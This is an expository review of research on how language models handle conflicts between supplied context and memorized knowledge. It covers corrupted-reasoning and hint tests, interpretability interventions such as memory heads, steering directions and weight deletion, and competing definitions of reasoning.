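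The worked examples probably explain much of the contrast with Samsami's results. Removing them raised the Qwen3 models' scores by an average of 30 points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised them by 7.5. A model that is good at picking up patterns from examples will also pick up false ones. The automatic scoring may slightly exaggerate the problem. Li and colleagues had people check 100 responses that mentioned both answers. The checkers found that 54 settled on the real answer, but the scorer had marked 7 of those as following the theory.

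Small models do poorly even without worked examples. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on misleading passages. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the wrong answer planted in the passage, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right.

### Planting a mistake in a chain of reasoning

A false statement can also appear inside a worked solution. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 10. The correct steps for finding how many pens are left are 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 10 = 86. A researcher changes 96 to 98 in the first step, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The model has carried the mistake forward if it goes on to 88, and has corrected it if it writes that 12 × 8 is really 96.

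Researchers disagree about which result is good because they use the test for different purposes. Someone studying robustness wants the model to correct the mistake, but someone studying whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it, may take 88 as a good sign because changing a step changed the result.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied robustness in nine open-weight reasoning models. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. The model then continued eight times from each altered chain, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

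Most models recovered almost every time, though less reliably when the change came early. In one comparison, with changes 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 94.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 65.3%. The strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps, with a chance to reason between steps.

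Recovery often made the reasoning longer. The table shows the average change in length, in percent, for three of the models.

| Change to the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | +14 | +1 | +8 |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37 | −62 | −44 |
| Random characters in one step | +111 | +6 | +6 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +665 | +54 | +167 |
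| Wrong reasoning step | +32 | +10 | +16 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +66 | +15 | +18 |
| Start of reasoning about another topic | +146 | +22 | +35 |

An irrelevant paragraph had a far larger effect than a wrong step. The seven changes also made the reasoning of another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, four to seven times as long, even when the inserted step was correct. Added length therefore does not measure how hard a mistake was to fix.

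von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to expressions of doubt such as "Wait", which became more common after most of the changes. In one case, a model rejected an invented fact about multiplying by 9 and returned to the equation in the problem. But it also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, before deciding that the step was fine. Doubt therefore seems to start a check, and doesn't show that the model has already found an error.

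On the logic problems, forcing the models to write "Wait" after a change to their reasoning raised recovery from an early switch to another topic by 20.5 points. It raised recovery from a wrong step by less than one point, perhaps because most models already recovered from wrong steps. Paraphrasing, which removed expressions of doubt, reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. It was also the only change that rewrote all of the reasoning up to that point, so removing those expressions may not be the only reason accuracy fell.

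### When the last line gives the answer away

Many written solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 86." *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this line can distort the results of tests that corrupt reasoning. Garcia corrupted the beginning, middle or end of completed solutions to school mathematics problems, then gave them to models.

Corrupting the last third of the solutions lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. Garcia then removed only the final answer statement and corrupted the last third again. This time accuracy fell by only 4 points. Most of the original loss had therefore come from changing an answer that the model could copy, rather than from corrupting the final reasoning steps.

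Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table shows how often, in percent, two models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Wrong reasoning had little effect when the answer line was right. When the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model wasn't ignoring the steps. In a separate test with no answer line, the same model solved 58% of problems from the steps, compared with 6% from the question alone.

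The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer was in the last line, but 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header before the question.

The effect was much weaker in some larger models. Given correct steps and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5 32B answered correctly 94% of the time and gave the wrong answer 1% of the time. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3 14B gave the wrong answer 48% of the time and Qwen 2.5 14B only 6%. Garcia didn't test the largest commercial models. Removing the line also caused problems. One replacement sentence led Phi-3 mini to put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers, and even a more neutral one lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions from 61% to 27%. The 19-fold figure is therefore best treated as a result for one small model.

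Any corrupted-context probe can have this confound if the altered text contains the answer the researcher is looking for. A hint that "the correct answer is A" supplies a letter to copy, and the altered Dickens line supplies "warmest". *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor a token merely because it appeared in the prompt. In the model families tested, from about 100 million to 13 billion parameters, larger models resisted misleading statements better but copied arbitrary tokens more. A probe that mixes misleading statements with arbitrary tokens could therefore show resistance rising or falling with model size, depending on how much of each it contains.

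Garcia proposes three controls for studies that corrupt reasoning:

1. Ask the question without the supplied reasoning, to check that the model needs it.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

Garcia also recommends repeating the test with the answer line removed. The question-only control matters for von Recum's results too, because the nine models had already solved every problem. A model could therefore recover by solving the problem again from the question, which is useful but doesn't require checking the steps or finding the planted mistake.

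### Right hints and wrong hints

Anthropic researchers used multiple-choice questions with hints, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", to test whether models admitted using the hints. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models and, in some settings, hardly at all. In July 2026, researchers repeated the test on thirty models and separated right hints from wrong ones. All the models still followed some hints, but followed wrong ones less often than right ones.

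The kind of hint also mattered. Wrong answers in what looked like leaked grading code swayed Claude Sonnet 4.5 most, while a user's mistaken opinion had almost no effect. A model can therefore seem to resist false text in a test that uses only one kind of hint.

A hint is worded the same way whether it points to a right or a wrong option, so a model that responds differently to the two must be using something else, such as its knowledge of the subject or a solution it has worked out. This suggests that models evaluate supplied text to some extent. It also means that a test with only wrong hints will underestimate how much a model relies on hints in general.

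The comparison is flawed because a hint counts only if it differs from the model's original answer, which means right hints count only on questions the model first got wrong. Those questions are probably harder for the model, and it may be more likely to follow hints on them. It may also get them right on a second try without a hint. When the researchers asked such questions again without hints, up to five times in all, the models got about 41% of them right at least once. Some of the answers that seem to follow right hints must therefore come from ordinary variation between attempts. A fairer test would give right and wrong hints on the same questions and measure how often the answer changes without a hint.

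### Knowing which answer the task calls for

A program that always follows the prompt would get every FaithEval question with a false document right and every FakeContext-Bench question wrong, without having to judge whether the supplied text applies. A program that ignores the prompt's claims and looks up the real answer would do the reverse, also without making that judgment.

The answer scored as correct may not require more reasoning than the other one. In the force problem, 24 doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model that gives it has probably applied the user's formula to new numbers. A model that answers 8 may have noticed that the theory is false, or it may have used the textbook formula out of habit. Following or overriding the context is evidence about reasoning only if the researcher knows which one the task requires and can check whether the model's behavior changes with the task.

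A researcher could test whether a model responds to what the user wants by keeping the invented law, the examples and the numbers the same and changing only the final question. One version would ask what a physics instrument would measure, and the other would ask what the user's theory predicts. If the model reliably answered 8 to one and 24 to the other, a fixed habit of following or overriding the prompt could not explain its answers.

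## Measurements inside the model

The tests so far use only a model's written output. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand. Each layer updates the activations by adding to their numbers, and the last token's final activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

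An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information between tokens. It gives each earlier token a weight and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's activation. The other main part of a layer, the MLP, works on each token separately. Pythia-1.4B, a small model, has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 384 in total.

An intervention changes a value inside the model while it runs. A researcher can set an attention head's output to zero, multiply it by some factor, or replace an activation with one from a different prompt. If the answer changes, that part of the model influenced it. Observing that an activation differs between two prompts doesn't show that it influences the answer.

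### Copying with induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is" and the model has to predict the next word:

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token's activation a record of the token before it. The activation for "London" now records that "is" came just before.
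2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "is" looks for earlier tokens that followed an "is", and finds "London".
3. The head raises the probability of "London" as the next word.

The same steps would work with a nonsense word in place of "London", so a model can follow the context over its memory just by copying, without using geography. Matching a single word is also unreliable. In the altered Dickens line, "the" comes before both "best" and "warmest", so a head that used this rule would promote both. If the prompt ends in "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the last token is a colon, and the earlier colon came before "What", so the rule would promote "What". A model that answers "London" there must be using something more flexible.

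Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, show how copying and recall can compete inside a single head. They analyze a simplified model with two layers and one head in each. The second head attends both to the word it could copy and to the subject of the stored fact, such as Poland. It promotes the first word as it stands and converts the subject into the remembered answer. Recall wins if

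$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it promotes the copied and the remembered answer. With invented values of 2, 1, 1 and 2 for $C_1$ to $C_4$, the left side is 7.4 and the right side is 5.4, so the model copies. If more training on the fact raises $C_4$ to 3, the right side becomes 8.2 and the model gives the remembered answer.

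### Heads that favor memory or context

The search for such competition in real models began with *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which tested recall of world capitals using the question-and-answer prompts about Poland and London that Fouilhé and colleagues later adopted. Because a model's final activation is the sum of what all its parts have added, Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each head in Pythia-1.4B raised the score of "London" relative to "Warsaw". Some heads, which they named memory heads, consistently raised the relative score of the memorized city. Others, which they named in-context heads, consistently raised that of the city in the prompt.

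Multiplying the signal from one memory head by −0.7 reversed its effect. Across 62,992 prompts, the model then gave the prompt's city 88% of the time and the memorized city 4% of the time. Pushing the model toward the memorized answer was harder. The memory head promotes geographic information in particular, so it looks more like part of the model's knowledge of places than a general switch between memory and context. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similarly narrow head, which turns the names of countries into capital cities and is inactive in other tasks.

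*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the idea by removing whole sets of memory heads or context heads, and reported increases of 44.0% in the use of memory and 38.5% in the use of context. Both studies assume that a head keeps the same role across prompts.

Li and colleagues tested that assumption in Google's Gemma 2B. They set one head at a time to zero, first with a single false sentence in the prompt and then with a fluent passage supporting the false claim. The table shows the change in the false answer's probability for the four heads whose removal raised it most in the first test.

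| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads switched between promoting the context's answer and promoting the memorized one. The paper calls all four "context heads", although "memory head" would be a more natural name for a head whose removal helps the context's answer; the reversal is the same under either name. A head's effect depends on its input from earlier layers, so these labels describe its behavior with one kind of prompt.

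The effects of intervening on several attention heads don't simply add up. With fluent false passages, the probability of the memorized answer was 0.03 without intervention. Intervening on the single most effective head raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

The researchers' remedy is to run the model twice. They save the outputs of a few chosen heads during an undisturbed first run, then add scaled copies of those outputs during the second. On the proverbs from Memo Trap, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 24.5% to 75.4%, while adding an instruction to the prompt gave 23.9%. So for about half of the proverbs, the model could favor the requested ending but normally didn't. The method can also make a model favor memory over context. When fluent passages contradicted six kinds of facts, Gemma 2B gave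 the true answer 0.2% of the time by default and 73.4% after the intervention, so the memory was still available even though the model almost never used it.

### A knob for choosing the source

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to study when a model's choice between the context's answer and the memorized one becomes visible. This method takes the model's last step, which turns an activation into word scores, and applies it to the activation at an earlier layer. The result shows which word would score highest if the model stopped there. In every model family they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The model may make the choice earlier, in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

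Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found signs that a model's middle layers settle whether to answer from the context or from memory, and later layers retrieve the answer. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples to reliably follow instructions either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. Then they ran pairs of prompts that had the same false statement and the same question but opposite instructions, and copied the output of the attention heads at the last token from one run into the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, yet the context's answer became readable only after layer 24.

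They next looked for a single direction in layer 16 that carried the decision. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation, and any activation $h$ splits into a part along that direction and a remainder. The researchers kept the remainder and set the other part themselves:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Here $u$ is the direction, a unit vector, and $c$ is the setting of the "knob", 6 for the context and −6 for memory. With the instruction removed from the prompt and only $c$ selecting between context and memory, the model answered correctly at both settings for 83% of the questions. With the written instruction and no intervention, the figure was 95%.

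The same direction achieved 73% in the ordinary chat version of the model, which never had the special training. In the base version, it scored 0% when the prompt contained no examples but worked well when there were examples. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Versions of Llama that obeyed the two instructions better also had activations that lay further apart along this direction (a correlation of 0.908).

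This is better evidence than the labels on individual heads, because the paired prompts differ only in which source the model should use. But the knob selects a source without determining how the model uses it. Minder and colleagues note that the models did better when they could copy the answer. If the question is (5 + 1)/2, the model can copy the answer from a context that says "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", but a context that says "5 + 1 = 8" requires one more step to reach 4.

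### A single direction for reasoning

A bolder claim is that one direction separates reasoning itself from recall. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculate it as a difference between two averages:

$$r = \text{mean activation on reasoning questions} - \text{mean activation on memory questions}$$

To sort the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each item in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it requires. The reasoning group consisted of items rated above 0.5 plus school mathematics problems. Trivia and Chinese humanities questions were added to the memory group. The direction separated the groups in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction closely tracked GPT-4o's rating (a rank correlation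 of 0.84).

The researchers then added a multiple of $r$ to the activations for reasoning questions and subtracted one for memory questions, using separate questions to choose the multiple. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, but only from 61.9% to 63.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral 7B gained about one percentage point on each. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro's memory questions rose steadily as the multiple of $r$ decreased from positive to negative.

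Pushing the models toward memory also lowered their performance on mathematics problems. Performance fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers and other details of GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had memorized some of the GSM8K problems. That is plausible, although performance on the varied problems might be more sensitive to any disturbance.

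In another experiment, the researchers collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. After they pushed the activations to the side that matched GPT-4o's rating, the model got 21% right. The score started at zero, so any change could only raise it, and guessing among the ten options of a typical MMLU-Pro question would get about 10% right.

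One of their examples shows how uncertain the labels are. The question is how fast a sound wave of frequency 4*f* travels through air if one of frequency *f* travels at speed *v*. The answer is *v*, because speed doesn't depend on frequency. GPT-4o's rating makes this a memory question, but a student who recalled that principle and applied it to the new frequency could fairly claim to have reasoned.

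Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* that distinct groups of neurons are involved in memorization and generalization, and that intervening on them steers a model toward one or the other.

### Deleting weights used for recitation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2025) changed the weights instead of the activations. They used curvature, which is how sharply the loss, or prediction error, rises when the weights are changed slightly in a particular direction. A change that ruins one memorized passage may hardly affect other texts, so its curvature is low when averaged over many texts. The average is higher for a change that affects predictions on many texts.

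The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. They recorded the activations entering certain weight matrices in the MLPs, and the gradients at the other end, which show how the loss responds to each output. This let them split each matrix into components and estimate the average curvature of each:

$$\text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \, \mu_j$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th pattern in the gradients and $\mu_j$ is the strength of the $j$-th pattern in the activations. In layers 23 to 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total and deleted the rest.

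Given 64 tokens of a memorized training passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 tokens without error 99.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the edited model. For historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows how much of the original model's accuracy the edited model kept on different kinds of tasks.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
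|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, with no source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The difference between the second and third rows is most relevant to conflicts between context and memory. The edit made the model worse at recalling facts but left it almost as good at finding them in a supplied text. Recall fell most for rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on some common kinds of facts barely changed.

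People usually count arithmetic as reasoning, but the edit impaired it more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

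A simpler edit, which deleted the parts of a matrix that contributed least to it, reduced recitation about as much in this model, to 3.0% and 17.5%, so curvature may not be essential to finding these weights. Giving the edited model altered quotations would test the present question more directly. If the deleted weights had biased it toward the original wording, it should now follow the alterations more often.

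### Correct sums beneath memorized errors

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that a model can both recall and calculate on the same problem, so these separation results do not mean that it does only one or the other. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. One of these was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the right answer is 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the right one, so the model could reproduce it only by memorizing it.

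The model learned to add before it memorized the wrong answers in its training data. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the problems with wrong answers, although it had never seen the correct sums for them. After it memorized the errors, it still added new numbers correctly.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to the finished model on the problems for which it had memorized wrong answers. At the second-to-last layer, the highest-scoring token was the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So in many cases the model had computed at least the start of the right answer before it produced the wrong one.

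The researchers used another task to test whether the memorized answer depends on the intermediate results, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. A model that has memorized a wrong answer to the whole question could give it without identifying Drew. But erasing the information about Drew from the model's activations made the memorized answer substantially less likely, though it affected correctly derived answers more. The experiment covered only the questions about people, so it doesn't show that memorized sums depend on correct ones.

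Memorization was still partly separable. In the addition model, it worked largely by slightly shifting the activity of neurons that already helped with addition, mainly in the higher layers. When the researchers restored the activity from before memorization, the model made far fewer of the memorized errors and still added accurately. This is compatible with Goodfire's result, since deleting weights in late layers might remove shifts like these and leave the underlying calculation intact.

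The models in this study are tiny, and their memorized errors are random exceptions to a rule that otherwise always holds. Large models may process famous riddles differently. But the study shows that a recited answer is poor evidence that the model never computed the right one. For example, a model that answers 12 hours to the drifting boat problem may have partly computed the correct answer, 2 hours.

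### Detecting familiar passages from activations

When the supplied text agrees with what the model memorized, the model gives the same answer whichever source it used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a difference in the activations. They run a model with and without a supplied passage. At each of several layers, they subtract one last-token activation from the other and reduce the difference to a single number. A simple statistical classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the training data.

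The tests covered nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each on 250 Wikipedia passages. The detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random passage that wasn't in the training data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while the best of three methods based on a passage's predictability scored 0.55 to 0.60.

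Several controls gave the results expected of a real signal. With shuffled labels, the score fell to about 0.50. Four different prompt wordings gave nearly the same results. Choosing unseen passages on topics similar to those of the training passages changed the score by at most 0.06 in the three models tested. The detector also did well on a set of book passages (0.84 to 0.97), but it performed at chance (0.48 to 0.55) on MIMIR, another benchmark of seen and unseen texts.

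The detector doesn't show whether a particular answer came from memory or from the prompt, although the paper's subtitle refers to detecting when models rely on memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen a passage in training and still answer by reading it in the prompt.

The detector may not even be recognizing training data. The "seen" Wikipedia passages date from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but the models came out in 2024, and Llama 3.1's training data run to late 2023. The models may therefore have trained on many of the "unseen" passages too. The detector could be responding to the age of a passage, which matching by topic wouldn't remove. Its failure on MIMIR is consistent with this, because that benchmark takes both of its groups from the same collection of texts. The researchers instead attribute the failure to a difference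 in origin between MIMIR's two groups.

A better test would control whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt. Researchers could train a model on half of a set of invented documents, force it to answer from memory in some trials and from the prompt in others, and check whether the detector can tell these trials apart.

### From a difference between tasks to a claim about reasoning

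Hong and colleagues use a difference between two sets of questions to infer that a feature governs reasoning, but the sets differ in many ways. School mathematics problems contain numbers, take several sentences to state and need a worked solution, while trivia questions are short and ask for a name. Any of these differences would show up in the average activations. The researchers reply that the same direction separates questions across subjects, languages and formats. This makes a particular vocabulary or subject an unlikely explanation, but the direction could still reflect whether a question will take several steps to answer, which can vary within any subject, language or format. Differences in the last layers are even weaker evidence, because activations there mostly reflect the word the model is about to write, as in the FaithC4 measurements.

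The intervention changes the model's accuracy, so the direction must influence its answers. But the direction could improve the model's reasoning without being that reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt often raises accuracy too, though the phrase isn't the model's reasoning. The direction could help in the same way if it merely leads the model to write longer solutions.

Researchers could test whether the direction controls the balance between reasoning and recall by using matched pairs of questions, like those in the knob study, which would remove most of the differences between the questions. For example, they could pair altered riddles whose originals a model has demonstrably memorized with unfamiliar riddles of equal difficulty. If the direction does control the balance, a push toward reasoning should stop the model from answering that the cowboy's horse is called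 Sunday, and should change its answers to the unfamiliar riddles much less. Comparing this push with others of equal size, in random directions and in a direction fitted to question length, would show how much of the gain is specific to the direction being tested.

Intervening on one specific step would be more convincing evidence under any definition of reasoning. In base 9, 21 + 34 is 55 without a carry, while 27 + 62 requires carrying a 1 into the second column. If researchers found the part of the activation that represents this carry and transplanted it from the second sum into the first, a model that uses the carry in its calculation should answer 65. An intervention that only made the model more careful would leave the answer at 55.

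## Whether following the context counts as reasoning

Researchers can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it reasoned, because they use the word differently. The altered boat problem from RoR-Bench is a good test case. A boat with a speed of 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and the problem asks how long the return trip takes. The correct answer is 2 hours. In the original problem, the boat sails downstream instead of drifting, and the answer is 12 hours. Suppose a model has been shown to remember the original and answers "2 hours" to the altered version. It has followed the context, and it can't have copied the answer from the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain it.

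### What different definitions make of the same answer

Many researchers use "reasoning" for whatever lets a model succeed beyond its training examples. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses the word roughly this way, comparing play in well-known positions, where recall helps, with play in new ones, where a model has to generalize. It found persistent weaknesses in positions unlike the training data, and each token of written reasoning helped less there. By this standard, answering "2 hours" counts as reasoning if drifting boats were new to the model, but a single right answer could be luck. It's also unclear how new the problem has to be, since a new sentence can involve familiar arithmetic.

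*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring success across a whole family of tasks. In its tasks, models put items in order using a set of comparisons. Changing the vocabulary alone changed how the models ranked. Writing out steps and further training both raised scores, but substantial failures remained. o1 solved the boat problem only when told both that the boat drifted and that it floated, so its success there wouldn't meet this standard.

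Nwadike and colleagues care about the steps instead of the range of problems. They describe reasoning as a search in which each step works on the result of the one before:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, each $s$ is the model's results so far, and each $f$ is a step. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop have to depend on the results so far. A model might have learned to run the same few calculations on every river problem. It would get "2 hours" without searching, and Nwadike and colleagues would call this comprehension, meaning learned associations that survive rewording. Another model might search, starting with 8 × 18 and then backtracking because a drifting boat adds no speed of its own. Both models would give the same answer, so we could distinguish them only by their steps.

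This definition excludes some things people ordinarily call reasoning. "All whales are mammals and this is a whale, so this is a mammal" is a textbook inference, but it takes one obvious step and involves no search.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, place language models' behavior between mere repetition and what they call advanced reasoning. In their view, a model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation. In one of their examples, a model completes the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model isn't just repeating the most common text. But the examples in the prompt have already shown it the pattern of adding one to each sum.

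Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues place this ability on a scale from education research that begins with remembering, understanding and applying. A student who understands parts of speech can explain what a verb is and recognize familiar ones. A linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language is applying that knowledge, because nobody has supplied the generalization. They argue that language models reach understanding but not application. They would presumably say that the word "drifts" led the model to the right kind of river problem, and that the model then extrapolated to get "2 hours".

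Their evidence includes planning problems about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of these, while people solved 78%. When researchers consistently replaced the ordinary words with unrelated ones, GPT-4's score fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one, although the problems' structure stayed the same. This is good evidence about GPT-4 but weaker evidence of a general limit, since Gemini 2.5 Pro later did almost as well on short programs with swapped operators as on ordinary ones.

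The theory is also hard to test, because its proponents can attribute success on an unfamiliar task to a useful pattern in the training data, and failure to the lack of one or to a prompt that didn't trigger it. To make a prediction that could prove the theory wrong, researchers would need to say in advance which patterns the data support, but the training data for most leading models are secret.

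Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning as applying rules to beliefs and evidence. The rules may deal with uncertainty, but a reasoner must execute them exactly every time. A "reasoning zombie" is a system whose output resembles a reasoner's but that has no such process inside. A model that reached "2 hours" by following a learned pattern that usually works would be a zombie by this definition.

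But Lawrence and Maasch also say that a process can be valid whichever rule the reasoner selects. A model that treats the drifting boat as a sailing boat, calculates 8 × 18 = 144 and divides by 12 to get 12 hours has applied its rules exactly. Its reasoning is unsound because it starts from a false premise, but it may still be valid. The few lines of code that print the second clause of the Dickens quotation would also qualify. This definition therefore separates reasoning from following the context, because a system can do either without the other.

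Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would drop the word and speak of inference, which in machine learning means roughly prediction. He proposes measuring how stable a model's predictions are when the wording changes and the logic doesn't. Suppose a model gives "2" a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.1 when the boat "drifts", but 0.6 and 0.4 when the current "carries" it. The distance between the two sets of predictions is

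$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.9 - 0.6| + |0.1 - 0.4|\right) = 0.3$$

A perfectly stable model would score 0. A second measure, 1 minus the probability of the correct conclusion, is 0.4 in the worse case here.

Højer argues that training rewards a model for matching the statistics of text and doesn't enforce logic, so any consistency is a by-product of the data. He is right about the training, but that doesn't show what the model learned. He describes a model as a function from recent text to probabilities for the next token. A calculator that prints its answer one digit at a time also fits that description, with probabilities of 0 and 1, and it follows the rules of arithmetic exactly.

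### Disagreement over the written steps

Several of these definitions concern the process, and the obvious place to look for it is the text a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects researchers' doubts about that text. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that writing out steps makes models more accurate, but says the steps needn't reflect what happens inside the model and many are unnecessary. In one study of open models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had almost no effect on the answer. In another, strings of dots could substitute for written reasoning.

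Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the steps a model writes out to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying the model reasons like a human would. He finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify each success.

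The studies of written steps don't show that the steps are useless. If 30–60% of them have almost no effect, the remaining 40–70% have some. People also write down things they turn out not to need. But the results mean that a convincing solution to the boat problem isn't enough to show how the model solved it. Nwadike and colleagues accept this and propose changing a step that should matter to see whether the answer changes accordingly. They also want researchers to check separately that each step is correct, because a model may rely on a wrong one.

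Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. For someone choosing a model, whether it does this reliably is probably a more useful question than whether it reasons. The label still affects how people read results. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the name as evidence. Readers could make the same mistake with a results column headed "reasoning" that records only agreement with an altered passage.

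### The case for the label

*Beyond Accuracy* (2024) defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) draws on Walton's work to define inference as using a rule to connect premises with a conclusion. If a model uses such a rule, its conclusions should change when the premises do.

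The boat problem allows many such changes. If the current is 5 km/h instead of 3, the boat drifts 40 km and returns at 10 km/h, which takes 4 hours. If the boat drifts for 6 hours on the original current, the return takes 1.5 hours. If it sails instead of drifting, the answer goes back to 12. Painting the boat red should not change the answer. A model that gets all of these right can't be reciting one stored answer, and it would need an implausibly large memory to store a separate answer for every combination of speeds and times.

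The best argument for calling this reasoning is that the model's answers depend on the premises in the way the correct rule requires, even though a famous version of the problem biases the model toward 12. Teachers credit students with reasoning on much the same evidence. They change the numbers or one condition and check whether the student's answer changes correctly, without examining what happens in the student's brain.

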